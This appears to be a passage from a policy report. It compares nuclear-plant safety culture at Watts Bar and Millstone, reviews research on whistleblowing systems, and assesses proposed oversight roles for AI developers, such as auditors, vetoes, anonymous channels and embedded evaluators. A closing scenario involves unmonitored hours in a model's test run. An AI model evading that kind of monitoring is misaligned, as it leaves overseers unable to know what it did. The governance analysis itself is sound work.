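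TVA had responded to the NRC's letter with 51 corrective actions. The consultants expected little lasting benefit from them because none dealt directly with the behaviour of senior managers. TVA questioned the consultants' methods and said that some of their information was out of date, but it generally agreed with their recommendations and accepted that management had helped cause the problem. In 2016 the NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar, the most for any US plant. Sixteen came in the last four months of the year, after TVA had carried out many of the actions. Some workers may have gone to the NRC because its letter had shown that the agency would listen.

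### Orders and penalties at TVA

In 2009, after investigations at TVA's Browns Ferry plant, the NRC had ordered TVA to review proposed punishments at all its nuclear plants to make sure that managers were not retaliating. TVA wrote a procedure, but its Watts Bar plant failed to follow it between November 2014 and August 2016. The NRC issued a second order as a result. *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical account, treats this order as a repeat of the first.

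The new order, NRC's *U.S. Tennessee Valley Authority, Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2017), added checks on TVA's compliance. A board chaired by a vice president has to review proposed suspensions and dismissals. Outside auditors had to examine the board's work every quarter for a year, then twice a year for two more. TVA also had to commission independent assessments of its safety culture and, for three years, include safety culture in the annual appraisals of plant managers and nuclear vice presidents.

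In November 2020 the NRC proposed three fines totalling $903,471 over the 2015 startup and cited two managers and a plant operator individually (NRC, 2020). None of the fines was for making operators afraid to speak up. The following July the NRC withdrew two of them (NRC, *2020 Reactor Actions*), leaving a fine of $303,471 for inaccurate information that a shift manager had given investigators.

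In a separate case, the NRC fined TVA $606,942 for alleged retaliation against two employees, one at the Sequoyah plant and one in the corporate office, who had complained of a chilled work environment. TVA appealed, and a panel of NRC judges ruled in its favour on at least three of the four violations, according to NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*. The NRC's staff then dropped the whole case, as the NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Joint Motion for Termination)* (2021) confirms. A ban on retaliation is binding law, but a manager's motive can be very hard to prove.

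By December 2019, nearly four years after the letter, NRC inspectors thought that Watts Bar "continued to make progress" on its work environment. That was an improvement on 2016, but the inspectors did not describe the problems as fixed.

### Why Millstone recovered faster

Outside orders can't be the whole explanation, because TVA had been under one since 2009. New managers don't explain much either. By April 2016, Watts Bar had a new site vice president whom some staff found more approachable, but many still doubted management's sincerity. At Millstone, the case of the two contractors arose under new leaders.

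The clearest difference is that Millstone could not restart until outsiders had checked its progress, whereas Watts Bar kept running. The shutdown gave Northeast Utilities a strong financial reason to fix its concerns programme, and the overseer made it difficult to fake improvements. The shutdown and the oversight probably worked best together. Without independent checks, the shutdown would have rewarded the company for whatever paperwork reopened the plant soonest. TVA had outside audits but no shutdown, and it progressed more slowly.

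However, two plants are too few to separate these causes. Millstone's reactors closed for refuelling or because of equipment faults, not because staff were afraid. Little Harbor also noted that the company was devoting extraordinary resources to its work environment. The NRC had a reasonable case for letting Watts Bar run in 2016, since it had found frightened operators but no serious safety violation, and closing a reactor is expensive for customers as well as for the owner.

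### Limits of the comparison with AI

David Robinson, who left OpenAI, wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear plants. A developer could copy some of what Millstone did, such as hiring an overseer who reports to both the company and a regulator, but other parts of the system would be much harder to reproduce.

American AI developers don't need a federal operating licence to train a model, so no regulator can keep a training run shut down as the NRC kept Millstone shut. A developer that pauses its next model can also keep selling the current one, while a closed reactor earns nothing. This makes a pause easier to accept but reduces the pressure to fix the problem quickly.

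Nuclear work also has settled standards. An inspector can compare a valve with its written specification, and a hospital can compare a dose with the prescription, but AI safety testers often have to argue about what the standard should be. For example, when two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not properly monitoring its models, there was no agreed rule for how much monitoring was enough.

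The NRC also stations resident inspectors at power plants. They can walk into the control room, read the logs and talk to operators without waiting for the company to report an incident. AI regulators mostly depend on what developers tell them, and developers sometimes don't know what their agents have done. Resident inspectors can still miss a lot. At Watts Bar, the control room logs left out the events of 11 November 2015, and the NRC did not learn of the possible violations until later that month.

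## Studies of complaint systems across many organisations

Millstone and Watts Bar are only two plants, and what happened there may be unusual. Some researchers have compared complaint systems across hundreds of companies. They could rarely see how a company had dealt with the cause of each complaint, so they instead studied lawsuits, fines and who stayed in management.

### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

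Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from 2004 to 2017 at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and other reporting systems to employers. The Corporate Research Project, part of Good Jobs First, supplied data on government fines, according to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*.

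Companies whose staff used the system more had less legal trouble afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less in total settlements (Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*). The association was stronger over three years. A company one standard deviation above the average uses its hotline more than roughly five in six other companies. If the average company had 100 pending lawsuits, this company would have about 96.

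This doesn't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits. A well-run company might train its managers in employment law and also put up posters about its hotline. The training would prevent lawsuits and the posters would bring in reports, so the company would have more reports and fewer lawsuits even if nobody acted on the reports. Older and more profitable companies used their systems more, which fits this explanation. Researchers can adjust for age and profit, but good management is much harder to measure.

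The result is also worth taking seriously because the companies with the most reports had fewer lawsuits, when they should have had more if heavy use mainly reflected widespread wrongdoing. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) concludes that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems. Many executive teams apparently believed otherwise. According to NAVEX's *Research*, compliance officers told the researchers that their leaders' goal was zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling staff about the hotline.

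All the companies in the study were NAVEX customers, so it can't show how they would have fared without a hotline. Fewer lawsuits also don't necessarily mean that a company fixed the underlying problem, because it can avoid a lawsuit by satisfying the person who complained and changing nothing else.

### How a complaint becomes a management problem

Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991, published in a journal in 1993) interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside American organisations for *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*. The complaint handlers tended to treat civil rights law as a general standard of fairness and good management. They often recast discrimination claims as ordinary management problems, such as poor communication or personality clashes, and tried to restore good working relations.

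Suppose an accountant complains that her supervisor never promotes women. The complaint handler talks to both of them, decides they don't get on, and moves her to a team with a better manager. She gets a promotion there a year later and is pleased with how the company treated her. The handler closes the case as resolved. But nobody has examined the supervisor's other promotion decisions, and the next woman on her old team has the same problem.

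The handler may not have been dishonest. Supporters of internal procedures argue that these procedures can solve a much wider range of problems than the law can, and the accountant may well prefer a quick transfer to years in court. But a transfer treats the problem as a dispute between two people, when its cause is how one of them makes decisions. A company could handle a safety complaint the same way. If an engineer objects that a manager keeps cutting tests short, the company could treat this as a disagreement about workload and move the engineer to another project.

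The study's main weakness is that interviews with complaint handlers show how they think about their work, but not how often the cause of a complaint remains after a settlement. The evidence is also more than 30 years old. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a more recent study of technology companies, drew on 25 interviews with people working on AI ethics and on observations at industry workshops. It describes a similar gap between the structures a company announces and what its staff do every day, which sociologists call decoupling. This study is also small, and ethics staff may be more critical of their employers than their colleagues are.

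### Grievance procedures and women in management

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) used an outcome that complaint handlers don't control, the share of managers who are women. Harassment causes women to quit, so a procedure that reduces it should raise that share. The researchers combined a survey of 805 companies' harassment programmes with the annual workforce figures that employers give the federal government, covering 1971 to 2002 (Harvard Gazette, 2019), and examined how the share changed after a company adopted each programme.

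The share of women in management fell after companies introduced grievance procedures for harassment, and rose after they trained managers to recognise trouble and support victims. The researchers explain the fall by arguing that formal complaints provoke retaliation. In a separate summary of the research, Dobbin reports that half of discrimination and harassment complaints lead to retaliation and that companies rarely punish the managers accused of discrimination. Workers who complain of harassment also end up with worse careers and health than those who suffer similar harassment and don't complain.

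The result is discouraging because a grievance procedure is the most obvious remedy, and many companies had one. Companies also had a legal reason to keep these procedures whether or not they worked. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in two cases that companies could use them to help defend against harassment lawsuits (Harvard Business Review, 2020).

However, the share of women managers is an indirect measure. Some companies may have adopted a procedure because harassment was already getting worse, in which case women might have left anyway. Recruitment also affects the share, and the data end long before the #MeToo movement made complaints more common. Later research is mixed. *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination* concludes that spending more on these procedures is unlikely to change discrimination outcomes much, but it also cites a finding that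 most US Postal Service employees were satisfied with theirs. Both could be true, since employees can be satisfied with a procedure that does little to reduce discrimination.

### Giving someone responsibility

Thirteen years earlier, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, had compared several ways of increasing diversity in management. They used federal workforce figures for 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and a survey of each employer's practices. Training and appraisals meant to reduce managers' bias had the least effect. Mentoring and networking did slightly better. Gains were broadest where employers made somebody responsible for progress, through a written plan, a committee or full-time staff.

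After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by roughly a fifth, and the odds for black women by roughly a quarter. The share of management jobs rises by less than the odds do. If white women held 20% of those jobs, a rise of a fifth in the odds would take them to about 23%. Training, mentoring and networking also worked better at workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity.

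This is encouraging for internal safety roles. A grievance procedure depends on the injured person to start and pursue a case, often against a manager with power over their career. A committee or full-time officer can check company-wide figures without waiting for a complaint and keep asking about them until they improve. In the earlier example, a diversity officer might notice that the accountant's supervisor had promoted nine men and no women.

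Employers that appoint such people may care more about the goal, so the appointment may not have caused all of the improvement. The study also doesn't establish how much authority the role needs, because it treats a written plan, a committee and a full-time manager all as responsibility. Promotions are also easy to count, whereas an officer responsible for AI safety would often have no equally clear figure to watch.

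### What AI workers know about their channels

AIWI, the AI whistleblowing group, surveyed staff at leading AI developers in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have, and that the vast majority had received no training on it. About half doubted their ability to judge whether a risk was serious, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

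These figures are quite uncertain. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network, then publicly invited responses. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried about their employer. They may also know more about whistleblowing than their colleagues, in which case ignorance of the policies is even more common than 55% suggests. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, quotes respondents but does not give their number, so 55% could mean 11 people out of 20 or 110 out of 200.

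The quotations help explain why staff might avoid a channel they know about. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. AIWI also reports a former insider's claim that managers automatically learned when someone took the whistleblowing training. If that is true, the company had made it risky for staff to learn how to report a problem.

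A newer AIWI survey, designed with Coventry University, is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by checking how people reached the survey and asking questions that only insiders would find easy. It promises anonymity and no collection of metadata, but on the same page it describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. This inconsistency could put off the people AIWI most wants to hear from. AIWI plans to publish a report but will not compare companies, so the results won't show which company's channel staff trust most.

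Surveys outside the leading AI developers give clearer numbers. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 123 software practitioners said there were ethical issues in their software, and 75 of them (61%) felt their opinions on these issues were valued. Of the 121 who answered a related question, 30 felt they could rarely or never intervene. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports a separate survey of 2,400 executives and employees. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, while 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Executives who believe employees are already comfortable doing so have little reason to improve internal reporting channels.

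### Ratings of whistleblowing policies

The most detailed comparison of AI developers' policies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards and EU law. It relied on published documents and companies' answers to its survey.

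| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The four leading companies scored fairly well on receiving reports and much worse on handling them. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic got zero for both. No company had a policy of monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation. All nine scored zero for measuring whether their systems work.

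The institute gave a zero wherever it found no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than a bad system. Some scores are debatable. For example, Anthropic got zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although it sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director. A high score doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta scored reasonably well, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces fines of $50,000 per breach.

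A company's score can depend more on the choice of checklist than on anything the company does. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its speak-up culture because one document, its safety framework, clearly promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Seven months later, the institute gave xAI 1 out of 10, marking the company down for everything it had left unexplained.

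AIWI rates only how much companies disclose. In 2025 it found that OpenAI was the only one of six developers to have published its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published its own. None of the six published the outcomes of the reports they received, whereas a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on their cases. The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

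### The missing measure

None of these studies followed a large sample of problems from first report to verified repair. Lawsuits can fall because a company fixed the cause or because it paid people not to sue. Staff surveys can show whether people would use a reporting channel, which is important, but even a trusted channel may still leave problems unfixed. Policy ratings show only what a company has promised.

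Hardly anyone counts verified corrections. The Future of Life Institute's list of measures a good company would track includes outcomes, speed, appeals, retaliation and satisfaction, but not whether anyone later checked that a correction had worked. AIWI comes closer by asking for "rectification summaries", though a company could write one without checking anything. England's figures on speak-up guardians don't cover corrections, and the evaluators at Millstone confirmed only two corrections.

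One reason may be that the check has to happen after the case is closed, when the complaint handler has moved on. A company may also prefer not to create a record of a failed correction, since a court could later ask for it. But large AI developers in California already have to tell covered employees each month what they have done about a report. They should therefore have a list of the corrections they claim to have made, and an outsider could pick 30 at random and check them.

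## Proposed roles for AI developers

Some writers want AI developers to employ internal auditors, who routinely check whether the previous year's corrections worked. Others would give safety managers a veto, give staff a contact outside the company, or put outside evaluators in its offices. Some other fields use versions of a rule that could be called "fix or explain", under which managers must correct a problem by a set date or explain in writing why they have not.

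### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) begins with the board's lack of information. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. Auditors can't stop a launch or order a repair, but the directors they report to can do both.

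Schuett proposes that auditors at an AI developer check whether the company skipped an important test and whether the people who built a model interpreted its test results too favorably. The auditors would also attend meetings and interview staff to see whether the company follows its safety framework. A pause is very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate.

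The December 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides the work into three levels. Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance whether its filters withstand a determined attacker; the systems around it, such as monitoring and access controls; or governance, including who may approve a release and whether bad news reaches the board. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its filters. Governance reviews are cheaper and stay valid longer, but a company can look well run on paper while its controls fail. In 2017, attackers used a known weakness that Equifax, an American credit agency, had left unrepaired despite its written policies for handling security incidents.

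Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Leading AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. Quarterly audits would come closer to keeping up with releases but would take a lot of the safety team's time. Auditors can also conduct unscheduled reviews of urgent problems, each taking six to eight weeks. Software that checks logs continuously can find some faults almost immediately, but someone also has to audit the software.

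An AI developer can employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. Staff auditors know the systems and can follow a correction for months, but people outside the company may not believe them. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also sell the company consulting services, and the company has to trust it with secrets. The paper favours a chief auditor on the payroll who brings in outside specialists. Companies can change the arrangement as they grow. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and was doing most of it in-house by 2024.

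Developers have good reason to limit access to a model's weights, because a thief who copied them could misuse the model without the developer's safeguards. But auditors who can't see technical records can judge only whether a control is well designed, and have to take the company's word that it works. Companies can reduce this problem by letting auditors view records in secure rooms during short, supervised sessions. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, this kind of access to the written reasoning of two models.

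Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. A company could recruit auditors from its own safety team, but they would need to avoid auditing controls they had recently helped to design. Executives also find informal ways to influence auditors. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, and eventually regulation, so that developers don't "grade their own homework".

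*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an industry of private auditors for the same reason. The White House accord already calls for an internal checking team and an outside auditor, and the White House's SI Force has since given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Managers will complain most about delay. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in the six months of safety work OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months more. He replies that rushing is also expensive. Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But those mistakes embarrassed Google without endangering anyone, and auditors looking for catastrophic risks might not have caught them.

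### A veto for safety managers

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it had no veto points. He wanted any risky release to require approval from the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. Each would also have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency. He compared OpenAI's structure to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against the launch but not prevent it.

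Akash (2024), in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, made the narrower proposal of giving a veto to the chair of the advisory group and the head of the Preparedness team. OpenAI adopted neither idea, as its *updating our preparedness framework* confirms.

The case for vetoes depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one. Suppose each of Mowshowitz's four layers would miss a particular danger 30% of the time. If the chief executive decides alone, the company releases the dangerous model 30% of the time. If all four layers must approve and they judge independently, it does so less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). But if each layer would also object to a harmless model 10% of the time, at least one of them will block it 34% of the time. Requiring all four approvals is still worthwhile if a bad release could kill thousands of people and a needless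 delay lasts a few weeks. In practice, vetoes would prevent fewer dangerous releases than this calculation suggests, because all four layers would rely on much the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes.

A commenter on Akash's post raised the more awkward problem that a veto changes who gets the job. A chief executive who is willing to hear objections from a cautious, independent head of safety may hesitate to appoint the same person once those objections are binding. The company could end up with a head of safety who has a veto but spots no problems, instead of an adviser who spots them and has to persuade others to act. OpenAI would be exposed to this because its leaders choose the advisory group's members.

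The board, rather than the chief executive, could appoint the veto-holder for a fixed term of several years and remove them early only for stated reasons. A company could also require a regulator's consent to early removal, as the EU's own institutions must for their data protection officers. Directors may also prefer someone agreeable, but those who don't run the company have less personal interest in any one launch date.

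Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a National AI Charter Act that would require each AI company to have a technical safety specialist on its board and an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Reporting to the board would protect the safety officer, but it wouldn't by itself give the officer a veto.

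A company could also make the holder more likely to use the veto by requiring them to sign each approval and state the evidence for it. Someone chosen for being agreeable would then leave a record of what they accepted. Personal liability, which money-laundering reporting officers in British banks already face, would add to the pressure, though it might also deter good candidates.

### An outside contact for staff

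A person with veto power can act only on the information that reaches them. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It followed reports that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' vested shares unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which bans criticism of the company. Six signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

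The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. If these processes failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without retaliation. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

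William Saunders, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* how the anonymous route might work. He proposes sending each report to every director, a regulator and a body of technical experts at the same time. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single director who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet. The expert body could announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue, but it could not order a correction.

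This role is stronger than a traditional ombudsperson's, but a company could have both. An employee who is unsure whether something is dangerous may prefer to talk to an ombudsperson first, while one whose manager has already dismissed a serious warning needs somebody the manager can't influence.

Companies will object that every extra recipient could leak trade secrets or the details of a dangerous ability. The signatories accepted limits to protect trade secrets and agreed that staff should try the confidential process first once an adequate one exists. Saunders would also require the expert body to protect the information it receives. A company that offers no adequate confidential process has weaker grounds to complain when an employee talks to a journalist.

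Developers and governments have since adopted parts of the letter. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through an outside tool and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. California and the EU have given staff a way to report concerns to regulators. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would extend state protections against retaliation nationwide, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

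The proposal for an independent expert body has made the least progress. Anthropic's outside tool passes messages to the company without assessing them. California's law doesn't cover reports to outside researchers, so an employee who consults an expert at a nonprofit risks dismissal for sharing confidential information.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts could learn more if they didn't have to wait for someone to contact them. In *send them in* (September 2026), Anton Leicht proposed permanently placing a few people from independent evaluation groups inside each leading developer. They would read internal messages, look through logs and ask to speak to executives. He argues mainly that many of the worst risks come from decisions made long before a release, such as how to set up a training run. He also complains that evaluators who investigate incidents at a company's invitation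 get only six days.

These evaluators could not give the company orders, but they would have the phone number of a government official who could intervene. The government could also ask them to investigate an incident or check whether the company had made a promised change. Bennett similarly argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", comparing it with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Bennett considers continuous access to information and close knowledge of one company more important than a desk in the building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies to verify a joint slowdown.

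In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This was one of his five elements of good AI legislation, which also included a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)).

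This seems to go further than the draft bill Anthropic had shown lawmakers in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under that draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess companies periodically. They would have to tell the department about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, but only a federal judge could suspend the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

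The SAFE AI Act would use government employees instead. Leicht prefers private groups, partly because the government lacks people with the right skills and he expects staff to stop talking when an official joins the conversation. He also considers placing officials inside private companies too intrusive, and points out that Americans criticise China for doing so. Another problem is that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

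Evaluators in daily contact with the safety team may come to share its views and want to join it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems already work for the companies that build them.

Leicht proposes making access compulsory, so that a company can't get rid of an evaluator it dislikes. He also proposes rotating the evaluators and building up several competing groups. He admits these measures would not remove the problem. A temporary ban on evaluators working for the company afterwards, like the one in the contract for Millstone's overseer, would also help.

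### Fix or explain

Among proposals for AI, Saunders's comes closest to requiring a named manager to correct a problem by a set date or tell the board in writing why not. In one of his examples, a company has 30 days to say how it will address a concern, and an employee who has heard nothing by then may talk to a reporter. But the company could meet that deadline by promising to look into the matter.

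Other fields already use elements of the proposed roles. American animal research rules set deadlines for correcting serious defects, European data protection regulators recommend written reasons for rejecting advice, and the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant had to respond to each of its overseer's recommendations.

The main advantage of a fix-or-explain rule is that it makes problems harder to ignore. Managers often neglect a problem without deciding to, because a launch is close and nobody has asked for an answer. The rule requires someone to make the decision and sign it. Because managers can still choose not to fix the problem, a chief executive also has less reason to appoint someone timid to the safety post.

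Managers' explanations for leaving problems unfixed can become routine. A legal department could write a paragraph about "acceptable residual risk" and attach it to every case. The board can make this harder by voting on each explanation and by having someone other than the manager check each claimed repair. It should also compare how many problems managers explained with how many they fixed. Forty explained and ten fixed in a year would be a reason for concern, even if each explanation sounded reasonable.

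### One complaint, five days before launch

Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that somebody switched off the monitoring for the last 12 hours of a weekend test run, so nobody knows what the model did in that time. The company plans to release the model on Saturday. Repeating that part of the test with the monitoring on and reviewing the results would take three days, so someone has to order the repeat by Tuesday night or the company has to delay the release.

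| Design | Who learns of it | Who can delay the launch | Who verifies the correction | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The auditors, then the board | The chief executive or the board | The auditors | The auditors save it for their next scheduled report |
| Veto | The head of safety, if someone passes it on | The head of safety | The head of safety's own testers | A manager treats it as a minor fault, or the head of safety does |
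| Outside contact | All directors, a regulator and the expert body | The board, or a regulator with the legal power | Nobody, unless the board asks someone | Each recipient expects another to act |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, then an official | The company's leaders, or a government with the legal power | The evaluators | The official does not respond in time |
| Fix or explain | The responsible manager and the board | The manager, or the board if it rejects the explanation | A person whom the rule names | The deadline falls after the launch |

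The veto is the fastest of these if the engineer's report reaches the head of safety, who then refuses to sign on Tuesday and holds the model back until the testers have filled the gap. But the engineer will probably tell the manager of the test run first. If that manager decides that the 28 hours of monitored testing were enough, the head of safety may sign on Friday without knowing that anything was missing.

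Auditors could confirm that the monitoring was off by reading the log on Monday afternoon, then telephone the chair of the audit committee that evening. They wouldn't need a full review for this, and one would come too late, ending more than a month after the launch. Continuous auditing might have caught the gap on Sunday, before the engineer did.

The outside contact lets the engineer bypass an unhelpful manager, but the process is slow. Saunders's 30 days would run out 25 days after the release. California's monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors could also come too late. Anonymity slows the process further if investigators can't ask the engineer which monitoring system failed. For a complaint this urgent, the channel would need someone on call who could reach a director the same day.

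An embedded evaluator might learn of the problem from the engineer's message in a company chat, without any formal report. The evaluator could then ask an executive what the model did on Sunday, and an executive with no answer might well postpone the launch. Forcing a delay would be much harder. Twelve unmonitored hours probably wouldn't meet the standard in Anthropic's October draft, under which the government could ask a judge to halt a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

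"Fix or explain" works here only if the deadline is the launch itself. The manager would then have to repeat the 12 hours before Saturday or persuade the directors that this was unnecessary. A good explanation might be that the missing hours duplicated a test that the team had fully monitored the week before. The directors could ask an auditor to confirm this by Wednesday, but if the explanation was false, they would have to postpone the launch.
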